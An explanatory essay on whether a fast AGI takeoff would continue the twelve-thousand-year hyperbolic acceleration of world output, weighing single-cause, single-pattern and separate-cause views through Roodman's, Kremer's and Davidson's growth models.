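# Fast AGI takeoff and the long-run acceleration of economic growth: one cause or two

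## Accelerating growth, fast takeoff and the question that joins them

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year. Estimates of GWP go back about twelve thousand years, and over that time the world economy has tended to grow faster as it got larger. Some forecasters think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually all the cognitive work people do, could make it grow much faster still. On one reading of the record, such a boom would be the final and fastest phase of an acceleration that began around the time of the first farmers. Whether that reading can be right depends on what sped up growth in the past and what would speed it up next time.

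### The long record

David Roodman compiled a series of estimates of gross world product in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation with an interest in AI. The series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, in 1990 dollars. That figure is an estimated population of 4 million multiplied by $400 a head, a standard value for bare subsistence. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so the early part of the series mostly reflects population. By 2019, gross world product was about $74 trillion, twice what it had been in 2000.

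The acceleration is easiest to see in how long output took to double. For the *Takeoff speeds report*, a study of how quickly advanced AI might arrive and spread, Tom Davidson calculated these doubling times from Roodman's series. The doubling that ended around 3000 BCE took about 1,300 years. The one that ended in 1500 CE took 539 years, the one that ended in 1870 took 83, and the latest, up to 2019, took 19. The decline was very uneven. The doubling that ended around 1100 CE took more than twice as long as the one before it, and the quickest, at 15 years, ended in 1977.

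### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate, and therefore its doubling time, stays constant. An economy that always grows at 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, whatever its size. World output has not grown exponentially over the long run, because its doubling time fell from more than a millennium to about two decades.

A simple formula covers both constant and accelerating growth:

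growth rate = s × size^B

Here s is a constant that sets the overall pace, and B, the scale exponent, determines how strongly the growth rate rises with size. If B is 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on size, and growth is exponential. If B is above 0, growth is hyperbolic. When B is 1, for example, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the technical paper behind the GWP series, estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%.

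Hyperbolic growth has a strange property: the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. To see why, write y for the size of the economy and y₀ for its size today. The economy then adds s × y^(1+B) each year, and the solution of that equation is

y = (y₀^(−B) − s × B × t)^(−1/B)

where t is the number of years from now. The bracket shrinks steadily as time passes. Because the exponent outside it is negative, y grows without limit as the bracket approaches zero, which happens when t equals y₀^(−B) / (s × B). But s × y₀^B is just the current growth rate, so the expression simplifies to

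years left = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

If the economy grows at 3% today and B is 0.55, the formula gives an infinite output after 1 / (0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. The first doubling takes about 19 years and the next about 13.

| Output, as a multiple of today's | Years needed, B = 0.55 | Growth rate by then | Years needed at a constant 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 4.4% | 23 |
| 4 | 32 | 6.4% | 46 |
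| 8 | 41 | 9.4% | 69 |
| 16 | 47 | 13.8% | 92 |
| 1,024 | 59 | 136% | 231 |

Each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before it, so infinitely many doublings fit into 61 years. The two paths differ by only a few years for the first two decades, which makes them hard to tell apart as they happen. The end date is also very sensitive to B. With the same 3% growth and a B of 0.1, it would be 333 years away instead of 61.

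The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. The usual assumption is that the formula stops matching reality at some point before the date when it reaches infinity. In 1960, for example, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to two thousand years of world population and predicted, evidently in jest, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020.

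A shortage of some input, such as energy or natural resources, could stop the climb, as could the time new inventions take to spread. Roodman points out that the equations treat innovation as infinitely small steps that spread worldwide instantly, whereas real innovations come in discrete steps and people adopt them slowly. An economy that grows in finite steps never reaches infinite size, but it can still become very large before the formula fails. In the example above, an economy that followed the curve for 50 years and then left it would already be about 24 times its present size, against 4.5 times under constant 3% growth.

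Accelerating growth does not always reach infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that if the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of size, the quantity eventually outgrows every exponential but remains finite at every date. The formula explodes because it assumes that the growth rate rises with a fixed power of size, and someone can accept that growth has accelerated without accepting that assumption.

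### Why the record can look like a straight line

Twelve thousand years of economic output fall close to a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic scales. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion are evenly spaced. If only the vertical axis, which shows output, is logarithmic, exponential growth appears as a straight line, and the actual record bends sharply upward away from it. The chart straightens this curve by also using a logarithmic scale for the years remaining until a chosen end date. On that axis, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years to go are evenly spaced.

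Hyperbolic growth becomes straight on this chart because the formula, once rewritten in terms of the time remaining, has the form

log(size) = constant − (1/B) × log(years remaining)

which is the equation of a line with slope −1/B. With B near 0.55, every tenfold cut in the time remaining multiplies output by about sixty. Roodman drew the chart with 2047 as the end date and extended the line to show where it leads: $500 trillion in 2037, $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, and $1.9 quintillion eleven months after that. The line never arrives at 2047, since there is always another tenth of the remaining time to cross.

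The fit is impressive, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions are only small deviations from it. But the chart gives the period from 10,000 to 1,000 years before 2047 the same width as the period from 100 to 10 years before it, so a departure of a few decades appears as only a slight bend at the right-hand edge. The 2047 date comes from the fit and is hard to reconcile with present growth. In 2019, an explosion in 2047 was 28 years away, which by the simple formula implies growth of about 6.5% a year, roughly twice the actual rate.

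### Artificial general intelligence and takeoff

Definitions of AGI vary enough to move forecasts by decades. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* uses a demanding one: AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks that a human can, including the cognitive part of physical jobs. For a plumber, that covers looking at the leak, choosing a plan and deciding each movement of the hands, but not making the movements. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level.

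Some people think AGI is already here. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither of them named a definition or a test, and that the field has no generally accepted one. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a review of Anthropic's latest model, concludes that AGI is "almost" here, even by a standard limited to intellectual tasks on a computer. World output has not departed from its trend so far. The International Monetary Fund expects it to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

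Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes months or a few years, and ends in far greater capability or far faster economic growth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as quoted by AI Impacts, defined "fast" more narrowly as minutes to days, and called months or years "moderate" and decades or centuries "slow". Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test based on world output, under which takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

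By Christiano's test, a smooth hyperbola with B at 0.55 counts as a slow takeoff, which is awkward for the view that a fast takeoff is the end of the historical curve. Each doubling on the hyperbola takes about 1.5 times as long as the next, so four-year doublings come well before one-year doublings. Another measure in the *Takeoff speeds report*, the time that growth takes to climb from 5% to 20% a year, also indicates a slow takeoff, since the formula gives 27 years. The curve reaches the speed that "fast takeoff" suggests only in the final years before the end date, after decades of conspicuously rising growth. A takeoff that began from today's 3% growth and finished within a few years would rise sharply above the curve.

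All this concerns output, and a jump in what AI can do is different from a jump in economic growth. Sarma and colleagues separate the dispute over how fast AI capabilities will improve from the dispute over how fast the economy will transform. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Differences in wording probably explain some of that 69-year gap.

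AI capability can jump while economic growth stays at ordinary rates. Regulation, caution or a shortage of equipment might keep powerful systems out of most workplaces for decades. Even without such barriers, physical limits could hold output back. In the growth model of the *Takeoff speeds report*, an unlimited supply of cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if technology and the stock of machines and buildings stay fixed. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, who mainly expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until a sudden catastrophe kills everyone. In that case, a takeoff would never appear in the economic statistics.

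Economic growth can also jump without a sudden leap in the technology. The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes an economy in two parts, one driven by AI and one not. The AI part grows at an increasing but unspectacular rate, and while it is small it barely affects the total. Once it makes up most of the economy, total growth rises sharply. Adoption delays could also shorten as systems improve, if more capable AI needs less help to fit into a business. That would compress the effects of years of progress in capability into a shorter burst of growth.

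### One cause or two

The historical curve tracks economic output, so the relevant comparison is primarily with an economic takeoff from AGI. A leap in capability belongs on the curve only if it raises output. AGI played no part in shortening the doubling time from thirteen centuries to two decades. If it nevertheless moves the world economy along the rest of the same curve, does one cause lie behind both accelerations, or does AGI happen to extend a trend that something else produced?

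There are three possible answers. On the one-cause view, the same mechanism drives both a fast AGI takeoff and the long-run acceleration of growth. The usual candidate is a loop in which more people find more ideas and those ideas support more people, with AI systems now taking the place of the people. On the one-pattern view, the mechanism can change from one era to the next, but the changes follow a single regularity, which AGI would continue. On the separate-causes view, the two accelerations have unrelated causes, and any match between an AGI takeoff and the earlier growth curve would be a coincidence.

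## The argument that one trend line needs one cause

Sammy Martin, an AI governance researcher, took up this question in an online comment in 2020, soon after Roodman's study appeared. Martin found it odd to treat a fast AGI takeoff and the economic acceleration of the past ten thousand years as the same trend. Whatever had sped up the economy, such as growth in population and wealth, seemed to have stopped doing so in the recent slowdown. If AGI then raised output along the same trend line, an unrelated cause would have taken over at just the right moment. Martin called that "clearly not possible" and concluded that a single factor would have to cause both. That factor would have been at work when people founded Jericho, one of the world's oldest towns, and would also have ensured that AGI brought explosive growth in the twenty-first century rather than the nineteenth or the twenty-third.

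The comment is short and informal. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Some driver made world output grow faster and faster for thousands of years.
2. That driver has weakened in recent decades.
3. AGI will carry output up the rest of the same curve.
4. If AGI had no connection with the old driver, it would be a huge coincidence for AGI to take over on the same curve just as the old driver gave out.
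5. A coincidence that large is too unlikely to accept.

If all five premises are true, one factor is probably responsible for both the old acceleration and the AGI takeoff. But Martin only supposed premise 3, to see what would follow from it. The conclusion is therefore that either a single factor is responsible for both, or AGI does not belong on the line.

The argument tries to explain a match between historical growth and growth from AGI, but nobody has yet observed that match because growth from AGI is still a forecast. The argument works best as a test of consistency. A forecaster who cites the historical curve as evidence for explosive growth from AGI needs to explain what connects the two, but one who bases the same forecast purely on studying AI does not.

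### Three meanings of "one phenomenon"

Two processes can follow the same equation for different reasons. Savings in a bank and bacteria in a dish both grow exponentially, but one grows through interest and the other through cell division. Likewise, growth from AGI might be hyperbolic for reasons unrelated to those behind the long-run acceleration of economic growth.

Two processes can also share a mechanism, meaning that the same kind of cause produces growth in the same way. Bacteria in two dishes grow by the same mechanism even if the dishes have no contact.

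The long-run acceleration of growth and a fast AGI takeoff can also be links in one causal chain, in which earlier growth produces AGI and AGI produces later growth. A fuse and the explosive at its end form such a chain, but an onlooker can infer very little about the speed of the explosion from how fast the fuse burns.

Martin's argument needs more than a shared equation, which would only restate the match. A causal chain could explain why AGI arrives after a long period of growth but, as with the fuse, not why growth then stays on the same curve. Explaining that requires either the same mechanism operating before and after AGI or some regularity that holds successive mechanisms to one curve. Martin asked for "a single causal mechanism that keeps us on the same trend", with AGI as its last step, which combines a shared mechanism with a causal chain. The reasoning supports only the weaker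 demand for some common factor. It therefore does not favor the one-cause view over the one-pattern view, and counts only against believing both that the causes are separate and that growth follows a single curve.

### The old driver and its weakening

Premise 1 needs a better cause than the ones Martin mentioned. World output equals population multiplied by output per person, so "population growth plus growth in wealth" describes the acceleration without explaining it. Something must have made population, output per person, or both rise faster as the economy grew.

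The long-run acceleration of growth has a plausible single cause. In a June 2020 comment on Roodman's study, the forum user Jc_Mourrat argued that it is no great mystery, because innovation raises growth and a larger population puts more effort into innovation. The economist Michael Kremer had found in 1993 that a model of this kind fits population estimates from a million years ago until perhaps two centuries ago. But the data are rough, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, judges in *A note on historical economic growth* that they fit accelerating growth reasonably but ambiguously. If growth instead accelerated in a few unconnected bursts, there was no single long-run cause for a fast AGI takeoff to share.

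Mourrat explains premise 2 by saying that above some level of income, people stop turning economic gains into more children. Mourrat adds that models of the early growth of anything tend to stop working eventually. This makes Martin's puzzle harder to explain, because if growth curves normally fail as the growing thing matures, a curve that fails and later resumes exactly where it should have been needs a special explanation.

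But the old driver may not have failed for good. Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment, and he leaves open whether the present one is permanent or a pause of a century or so. If it is a pause, growth could pick up again without AGI having to replace the old driver.

### Would AGI follow the same curve?

The third premise is the weakest. Roodman writes that if the patterns of long-term history continue, another economic explosion will take place, with AI as "the most plausible channel". This is a conditional claim about what could produce such growth, not a reason to expect AI to reproduce the old curve. A takeoff within a few years would overshoot that curve, so people who expect one reject the third premise, even if they cite the historical record as support.

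### When a match calls for a shared cause

The coincidence in premise 4 resembles a problem that philosophers have debated for decades. Hans Reichenbach proposed a rule for it in a book published posthumously in 1956. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), the rule is that if two events occur together more often than chance would produce, and neither causes the other, then they have a common cause, and the correlation disappears once one takes that cause into account. An older entry in the encyclopedia gives the example of two geysers a mile apart that erupt irregularly but nearly always together, so that anyone would suspect a common source. Elliott Sober argued in *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices* (2001) that the rule fails for quantities that keep rising. The sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have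 both risen over the years, so high values of one go with high values of the other, but the two have no causal connection. By the same reasoning, the fact that past growth accelerated and that AGI would also accelerate growth is weak evidence of a common cause. Martin's coincidence has to be more exact than that. Its two parts, the shape of the curve and the timing of the handover, are easy to confuse.

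To continue the same curve, AGI must preserve both the exponent B and the constant s in the growth formula. A change in B would alter the slope of the line, and a change in s would take output off the line even if B stayed the same. Suppose that B stays at 0.55 but AGI makes an economy of any given size grow ten times as fast. Growth jumps from 3% to 30%, and the formula reaches infinity in 6 years instead of 61. The equation keeps its form and exponent, but output rises above the old line at once. Two unrelated causes would have no reason to agree on both numbers, so it would be very surprising if they produced exactly the same curve.

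The timing of AGI's arrival has more leeway than the phrase "just as the old driver gave out" suggests. If AGI had arrived in 1900, it would have added its effect to a driver that was still strong, and output would have risen above the trend line. If it arrived in 2300, after three centuries of steady growth, output would by then be far below the line. But take again the economy with 3% growth and a B of 0.55, and suppose that its growth stays at 3% instead of rising. After 40 years, the trend line is only about twice as high as actual output, a gap that hardly shows on a chart where output rises more than 40,000-fold. After 60 years, it is about 700 times as high. AGI could therefore arrive at any point within about four decades and still seem to take over on time.

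A late arrival of AGI would also change the forecast only modestly. If AGI restored the old relation between size and growth after those 40 years, growth would step up from 3% to 5.8%, and the formula would reach infinity in year 71 instead of year 61. Martin similarly argued that the slowdown would stretch the timeline somewhat, so nobody should take a date in the 2050s seriously. That is sensible, but it makes the puzzle less demanding. If the end date can move, AGI only has to restore the earlier pattern of growth from a lower starting point, rather than return output to the original line.

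Rising incomes may explain the rest of the timing. They lower birth rates, and they also pay for the laboratories and computer chips that AI requires. The weakening of the old driver and the arrival of AGI would then have a common cause in Reichenbach's sense, without either producing the other. This could explain why both happen within the same century or so, but not why AGI should preserve the values of B and s.

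### How much a coincidence proves

"Clearly not possible" is too strong, since coincidences happen. How much a match should raise someone's confidence in a shared factor depends on how likely the match would be with and without that factor, and on how plausible the factor was beforehand. Suppose someone gives a shared factor a 1% chance and thinks it would make the match 50 times as likely. Seeing the match should raise that chance to about 34%, which still leaves coincidence more likely.

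A single cause could keep growth accelerating without determining when it explodes. Martin required the shared factor to have fixed the century of AGI's arrival since the time of Jericho, which makes it harder to believe in than necessary. Roodman added random shocks to the growth formula, fitted it to the historical record, and ran twenty simulated histories from 10,000 BCE. Growth exploded by 3000 BCE in one, but still had not exploded by 5000 CE in others. The median explosion date across all possible histories was 1527. Every run had the same tendency to accelerate, but much of the timing depended on chance. A believer in one cause can therefore say that it made an explosion likely at some point, but that the date could easily have been different.

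### Ways to escape the conclusion

The historical line may be too loose for there to be a coincidence to explain. If simulated histories in which growth explodes thousands of years apart all count as examples of the same process, a great many possible futures would seem to fit it. Someone could also redraw the chart with a new end date after AGI arrived and say that the trend had continued. This reading removes the puzzle, but it also removes most of the line's value as a forecast, because a trend that fits almost any boom gives little information about when a boom will come or how fast it will be.

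AGI may instead be a product of the trend, not its driver. Only a rich and technically advanced world can build it, so ten thousand years of growth helped cause it. What happens after AGI could still depend on facts about machine intelligence that have no counterpart in the history of farming or industry. This is compatible with the separate-causes view, since a process can bring something into existence without determining how it behaves, as a fuse sets off an explosive without determining the size of the blast.

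Growth during the takeoff could also depart from the trend line, either rising above it in a sudden boom or falling below it because AI raises output less than people hope. There would then be no match to explain. But anyone who argues this can't use the trend line as evidence for the takeoff and must rely on what they know about AI.

Martin also considered staying agnostic about the mechanism. The trend could still count as some evidence that an explosion is coming, as long as everyone admitted to "a huge blank spot" where the explanation should be. This is reasonable up to a point, since many trends have outlasted confident predictions of their end. But the May 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that the best way to predict how long a trend will last is to understand the process that generates it. A forecaster who knows how fast a disease spreads, how often patients recover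 and how many people can still catch it can do better than one who only extends the curve of past cases. Understanding the process matters even more when the forecast assumes that something new will replace part of it.

### Reinvestment as a possible common factor

Martin thought the single cause might be the mechanism in Roodman's study, in which societies spend part of their output on improving technology, and better technology raises output. Roodman illustrates this with an imaginary economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input triples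 from two units to six, and output rises ninefold to 36.

In this example, technology makes growth speed up. The economist Robert Solow's influential growth model from the 1950s assumed that technology improved at a fixed rate, regardless of the size of the economy, and the model settled into steady growth. One way to check the mechanism would be to see how the share of output that goes into improving technology has changed with growth. Nicholas Joseph, in another comment on Roodman's study, said he would like to see those figures.

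AGI seems to fit this account, because it is a technology that people fund with the proceeds of earlier growth. But Martin still found the idea strange. The claim is that one particular technology will make growth explode, and AGI would improve its makers' ability to think in a way that ordinary technology does not. He didn't see why the two should produce the same curve.

The contrast isn't absolute, because some older inventions also sped up the search for new ideas. Roodman mentions the printing press and the World Wide Web as ideas that helped other ideas spread. But a printing press only spreads ideas people have already had, while AGI could also come up with new ones. This difference doesn't appear in Roodman's example because the example measures all technology, from ploughs to AGI, as a single quantity. With AGI, a society could turn output directly into more researchers, without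 waiting twenty years for children to grow up. Reinvestment alone gives no reason to expect growth to keep its old pace after that.

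## The view that AI restores an old feedback loop

In Roodman's example of reinvestment, labour is one of four inputs. The strongest version of the one-cause view treats people as the central input, because they find the ideas that allow the economy to support more people. This loop stopped accelerating growth once richer families began to have fewer children. If AI systems can do the work of people, the economy can again turn output into more workers and researchers, which restores the loop.

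### Kremer's model

This argument draws on ideas that predate the interest in AI. The economist Simon Kuznets pointed out in 1960 that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries can benefit everyone. Julian Simon made a similar case in the 1970s and 1980s. Paul Romer's work on growth, especially a 1990 paper, explained why population size matters so much. Ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. Only one farmer at a time can use a plough, but any number can use its design, and inventing it costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion.

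Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined this with Thomas Malthus's assumption that technology limits how many people the land can feed. The demographer Ronald Lee had built a similar model in 1988. Kremer starts with production:

output = A × p^α × T^(1−α)

Here A is the level of technology, p is the population, and T is the fixed amount of land, which Kremer sets to 1. The exponent α, which is between 0 and 1, determines how much extra people raise output on the same land. If α is two-thirds, a value Kremer uses for illustration, doubling the population raises output by only 59%, so income per person falls by about a fifth.

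Income then determines what happens to the population. Write m for the income at which births and deaths balance. Above m the population grows, and below m it shrinks. The simplest version of the model makes this adjustment instant, so income never leaves m. Since income per person equals A / p^(1−α), the population must be

p = (A / m)^(1/(1−α))

When α is two-thirds, the outer exponent is 3, so doubling the level of technology leads to eight times as many people, each with the same income as before.

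The last step is invention. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Technology then grows at the rate g × p, where g is research productivity per person. The population equation implies that population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so

growth rate of population = g × p / (1−α)

A population twice as large grows at twice the rate. Because income per person stays at m, total output grows at the same rate as population. The result is the hyperbolic formula with B equal to 1, derived from assumptions about farming, births and invention.

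Kremer argues that population can drive invention even though populous countries have often been poor, because ideas cross borders, even if slowly. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire, but Belgians could use technology invented all over the world. The model therefore depends on the number of people whose ideas can reach one another. Crowding could still make people too poor to invent much. But Kremer calculates that, with land's share of production at a third, extra people would reduce total invention only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income.

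A more serious difficulty is that ideas may get harder to find. Kremer adopts a more general equation from the economist Charles Jones, in which technology grows at the rate g × p / A^(1−φ). If φ is 1, this is the original model. If φ is below 1, the same number of people produce slower percentage growth as technology advances. Combined with the population equation, it gives

B = 1 − (1−φ)(1−α)

If φ is 0, for example, each inventor adds a fixed amount to technology, and B is two-thirds. Growth remains hyperbolic even though each 1% improvement takes more work than the last.

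Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found that the model may no longer imply hyperbolic growth when φ is estimated from more recent data. For instance, a study of American research between 1930 and 2015 by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues implies a φ of about −2.1. In the formula above, that puts B just below zero, which makes growth almost exactly exponential. But the result depends heavily on land's share of production. If that share is a tenth instead of a third, the same φ gives a B of about 0.7. An economy that relied less on land could therefore have a stronger feedback loop than the farming societies the model was meant to explain.

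### How rising incomes broke the loop

Real populations take time to grow. In Kremer's fuller model, population growth rises with income at first and falls with it later. As technology speeds up, population must grow ever faster to hold income down, and it grows faster only if income slowly rises. Eventually technology outpaces even the fastest population growth. Income then climbs more quickly, and birth rates fall. Kremer mentions several possible reasons for the fall, including more education and higher wages, which increase the income parents give up to spend time on children.

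In this model, the feedback loop itself caused the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates as societies grow richer, which then interrupted the loop. Someone who believes in one cause can therefore explain why the acceleration ended without pointing to an outside event. The model also shows that human reproduction limited how fast the loop could run. Even if people had kept wanting large families, they could not have had children fast enough to keep pace with ever faster invention.

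Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, dates the break to about 1880, when birth rates in developed countries began to fall while incomes rose. After that, more output made people richer and better educated but did not increase the population. Ideas still raised output, so growth continued, but it no longer sped itself up.

In Jones's equation, technology grows at a constant rate only if p / A^(1−φ) stays constant, so population and A^(1−φ) must grow equally fast. Once population grows at a rate n that no longer depends on output, the growth rate of technology settles at n / (1−φ). With φ at 0.5 and population growth of 1% a year, that is 2% a year. If population stops growing, the growth rate of technology gradually falls toward zero.

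The American record fits this view only with further explanation. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, as Roodman notes, yet income per person has grown by a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820. Part of the explanation is that the number of researchers has risen exponentially. A country can keep raising the share of its people who do research for a long time, but not forever. Davidson thought it about 75% likely that population growth ultimately explains the recent steady growth.

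Davidson examined whether sharper diminishing returns to research could have ended the acceleration instead. In various growth models, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if higher output had still led to more people, despite the diminishing returns that economists have measured. In the same models, falling birth rates would have ended the acceleration even if ideas had become harder to find much more slowly than they did. This supports the broken loop as an explanation, but only as far as the models are right, and Davidson remained unsure.

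Parents who have fewer children often invest more in educating each one. Roodman includes this in an illustrative model, where better technology makes spending on population less productive and spending on skills more productive. The two effects offset each other, and growth still explodes. A fall in birth rates therefore breaks the loop only if education fails to make up for the lost population growth. It probably does fail eventually, since a person has only so many years in which to learn and work.

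### AI systems in place of people

In 2021, Davidson and Karnofsky, both then at Open Philanthropy, argued that AI could restore the loop. Davidson calls an input "accumulable" if more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because firms buy them out of what they earn. People were accumulable until about 1880. Davidson imagines that Google announces robots able to do any human job at lower cost. Firms could then expand the labour supply by building more robots, so labour would become accumulable again.

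Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* reaches a similar conclusion through a thought experiment about a machine, borrowed from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, that instantly copies people along with all their skills. Karnofsky estimates that with this machine the world economy could double every year, or even every month, until it reached some limit. A later essay in the same Cold Takes series, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, applies the argument to simulated people, whom a computer could copy like any other software.

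To see what closing the loop does, imagine an economy with 100 workers, in which output equals the level of technology multiplied by the number of workers. Technology starts at 1, and each worker adds 0.0001 to it every year. Ideas get harder to find as technology improves, because each worker's fixed addition becomes a smaller percentage of the total. In the first two cases below, the loop is open, so output doesn't affect the number of workers. In the last case, the loop is closed, and every 100 units of output add one worker a year.

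| Year | Loop open, constant workforce | Loop open, workforce grows 1% a year | Loop closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | output 1, growth 1% | output 1, growth 2% | output 1, growth 2% |
| 50 | output 1.5, growth 0.7% | output 2.7, growth 2% | output 3.2, growth 2.8% |
| 100 | output 2, growth 0.5% | output 7.4, growth 2% | output 21, growth 5.3% |
| 150 | output 2.5, growth 0.4% | output 20, growth 2% | output 11,000, growth 42% |

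Output is expressed as a multiple of its starting level. With the loop closed, output in the equations becomes infinite in year 157. The last two economies start identically, with workforce and technology both growing at 1% a year, and remain similar for several decades. They differ only in whether growth in output makes the workforce grow faster.

Suppose that the loop is open for the first 100 years, with the workforce growing at 1%, and then closes. By then, each worker produces 2.7 times as much as at the start, so the same share of output pays for 2.7% more workers a year instead of 1%. Growth immediately rises from 2% to 3.7%, and output in the equations becomes infinite 81 years later. The century of steady growth delays the explosion, but the technology built up during that time makes the restored loop stronger.

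Davidson's argument applies to anything that could make labour accumulable, not only AI. His other examples are artificial wombs, computer emulations of human brains, and a decision by everyone to have as many children as possible. This is a point in favour of the one-cause view, because Davidson identifies a condition under which growth should accelerate, and AI matters in his argument because it could meet that condition.

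Restoring the feedback loop would take more than capable software. Davidson compares the economy to making a cheese sandwich. If machines produce bread and cheese almost instantly but a person still has to assemble them, sandwiches appear only as fast as that person works. He uses this to explain why a century of automation has not made growth accelerate. As farming became more productive, it shrank as a share of the economy, and slower-growing activities came to determine the overall growth rate. AI would have to take over nearly all the essential tasks, or people would have to reorganise work to do without the rest. Karnofsky thinks that fully automating research might be enough for explosive growth, even if people still did some of the work in producing goods.

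Davidson himself gave only a probability of more than one in three that the robots he describes would lead to explosive growth, which he defines as growth in world output of over 30% a year. Raw materials, regulation and the time that physical experiments take could all limit growth. The closed loop tends to accelerate growth, but how far it does so depends on how soon growth reaches one of these limits.

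Growth could also speed up without the ideas loop. A firm that keeps buying laptops eventually runs out of people to use them. AI could replace both the laptop and its user, so additional equipment would remain useful without additional people. Output would pay for more equipment, which would produce more output. Davidson found that many growth models designed for the twentieth century predict explosive growth once equipment can substitute well enough for labour. Some of these models assume that technology improves at a fixed rate, without explaining why. This kind of boom would share only part of its mechanism with the past. Output would again pay for labour, but the acceleration need not come from having more minds at work on new ideas.

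### Why steady growth is hard to explain

Another argument for the ideas loop concerns growth in general. Roodman's fuller model has the same four inputs as the reinvestment example, and output is reinvested in each. It adds losses through wear, death and forgetting, and lets technology make reinvestment in any input more or less productive.

In theory, an economy like this can stand still if reinvestment exactly balances the losses, but that balance is unstable. Roodman simulated two economies that started with plenty of people and little else. One had 0.3% more technology, capital and skills than the other. The poorer economy sank into permanent poverty, while the richer one barely changed for a long time, then grew explosively around 1800. Roodman chose that date by adjusting the starting point.

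Constant growth is just as hard to sustain. Roodman shows that if output feeds every input, steady positive growth requires the parameters to satisfy an exact equation. With almost any other values, growth rates either rise without limit or turn into steady decline. Solow's model produces steady growth only because it assumes fixed growth rates for labour and technology.

The instability doesn't easily disappear when new ideas get harder to find. In Roodman's main example, it persists unless a 1% improvement in technology makes research spending at least 9% less productive. He calculates from American data that the actual figure is about 3%. That gap is wide, but the example gives fixed natural resources only a tenth of production, and the earlier formula shows that a larger share could narrow the gap considerably.

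In Roodman's theory, growth normally accelerates when output feeds every input, so steady growth needs a special explanation. People tend to assume the reverse, treating steady growth as normal and an AI boom as the strange prediction, because rich countries have grown steadily for generations. The fall in birth rates can explain that steady growth, since it took population out of the loop. AI would put a substitute for population back in.

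The theory doesn't prove that steady growth is temporary. In a model by the economist Pietro Peretto, market forces keep growth steady without an exact coincidence, because faster growth attracts new firms, which spread research spending more thinly. Davidson finds some of the model's implications implausible, such as the number of firms growing faster than the population, but he accepts that some other balancing force might exist.

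Instability can also lead to collapse. Roodman added natural resources to his simulation, with sunlight slowly renewing them and economic activity using them up. The extra resources brought the growth explosion forward by a thousand years, but the explosion then exhausted them and output collapsed. If AI restores the feedback loop, the theory that predicts acceleration also gives a reason to worry that the accelerating economy will exhaust what it consumes.

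### How much of the match the loop explains

Martin found it suspicious that AGI should continue a growth curve that had a different cause. The ideas loop makes the curve's general shape much less suspicious. If growth accelerated because more output led to more workers and ideas, and AI lets output do so again, growth should start to accelerate again for the same reason. The loop doesn't explain why AI should arrive when it does.

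The exact curve, however, depends on both B and the constant s in the growth formula. In Kremer's model, B depends on how much production relies on land and on how quickly ideas get harder to find. AI could change both, since a data centre needs far less land than the farms that would feed an equal number of human researchers, and AI might be better at some kinds of research than at others. There is therefore no obvious reason to expect B to keep its old value if AI restores the loop.

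The constant s is even less likely to stay the same, since it reflects what workers cost and how productive they are. If AI workers cost a tenth as much in the numerical example, 100 units of output pay for ten new workers a year. Growth then starts at 11% instead of 2%, and output becomes infinite after 32 years instead of 157. AI systems would also not be subject to the biological limit on how fast people can multiply, which held back the original loop.

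The one-cause view is therefore more convincing as an explanation of why growth would accelerate than as a prediction that growth would follow the historical trend. Forecasters can use the past as evidence that this kind of loop speeds up growth, but they need facts about the cost and abilities of AI to estimate how fast.

Roodman's theory gives a reason not to infer too much from the shape of growth. He shows that in a wide range of economies with several inputs, if the economy explodes, all of the growing inputs explode at the same moment, and each comes to follow a simple hyperbolic formula. A hyperbola after AGI would therefore fit the ideas loop, but it would also fit many other loops in which output feeds the things that produce it.

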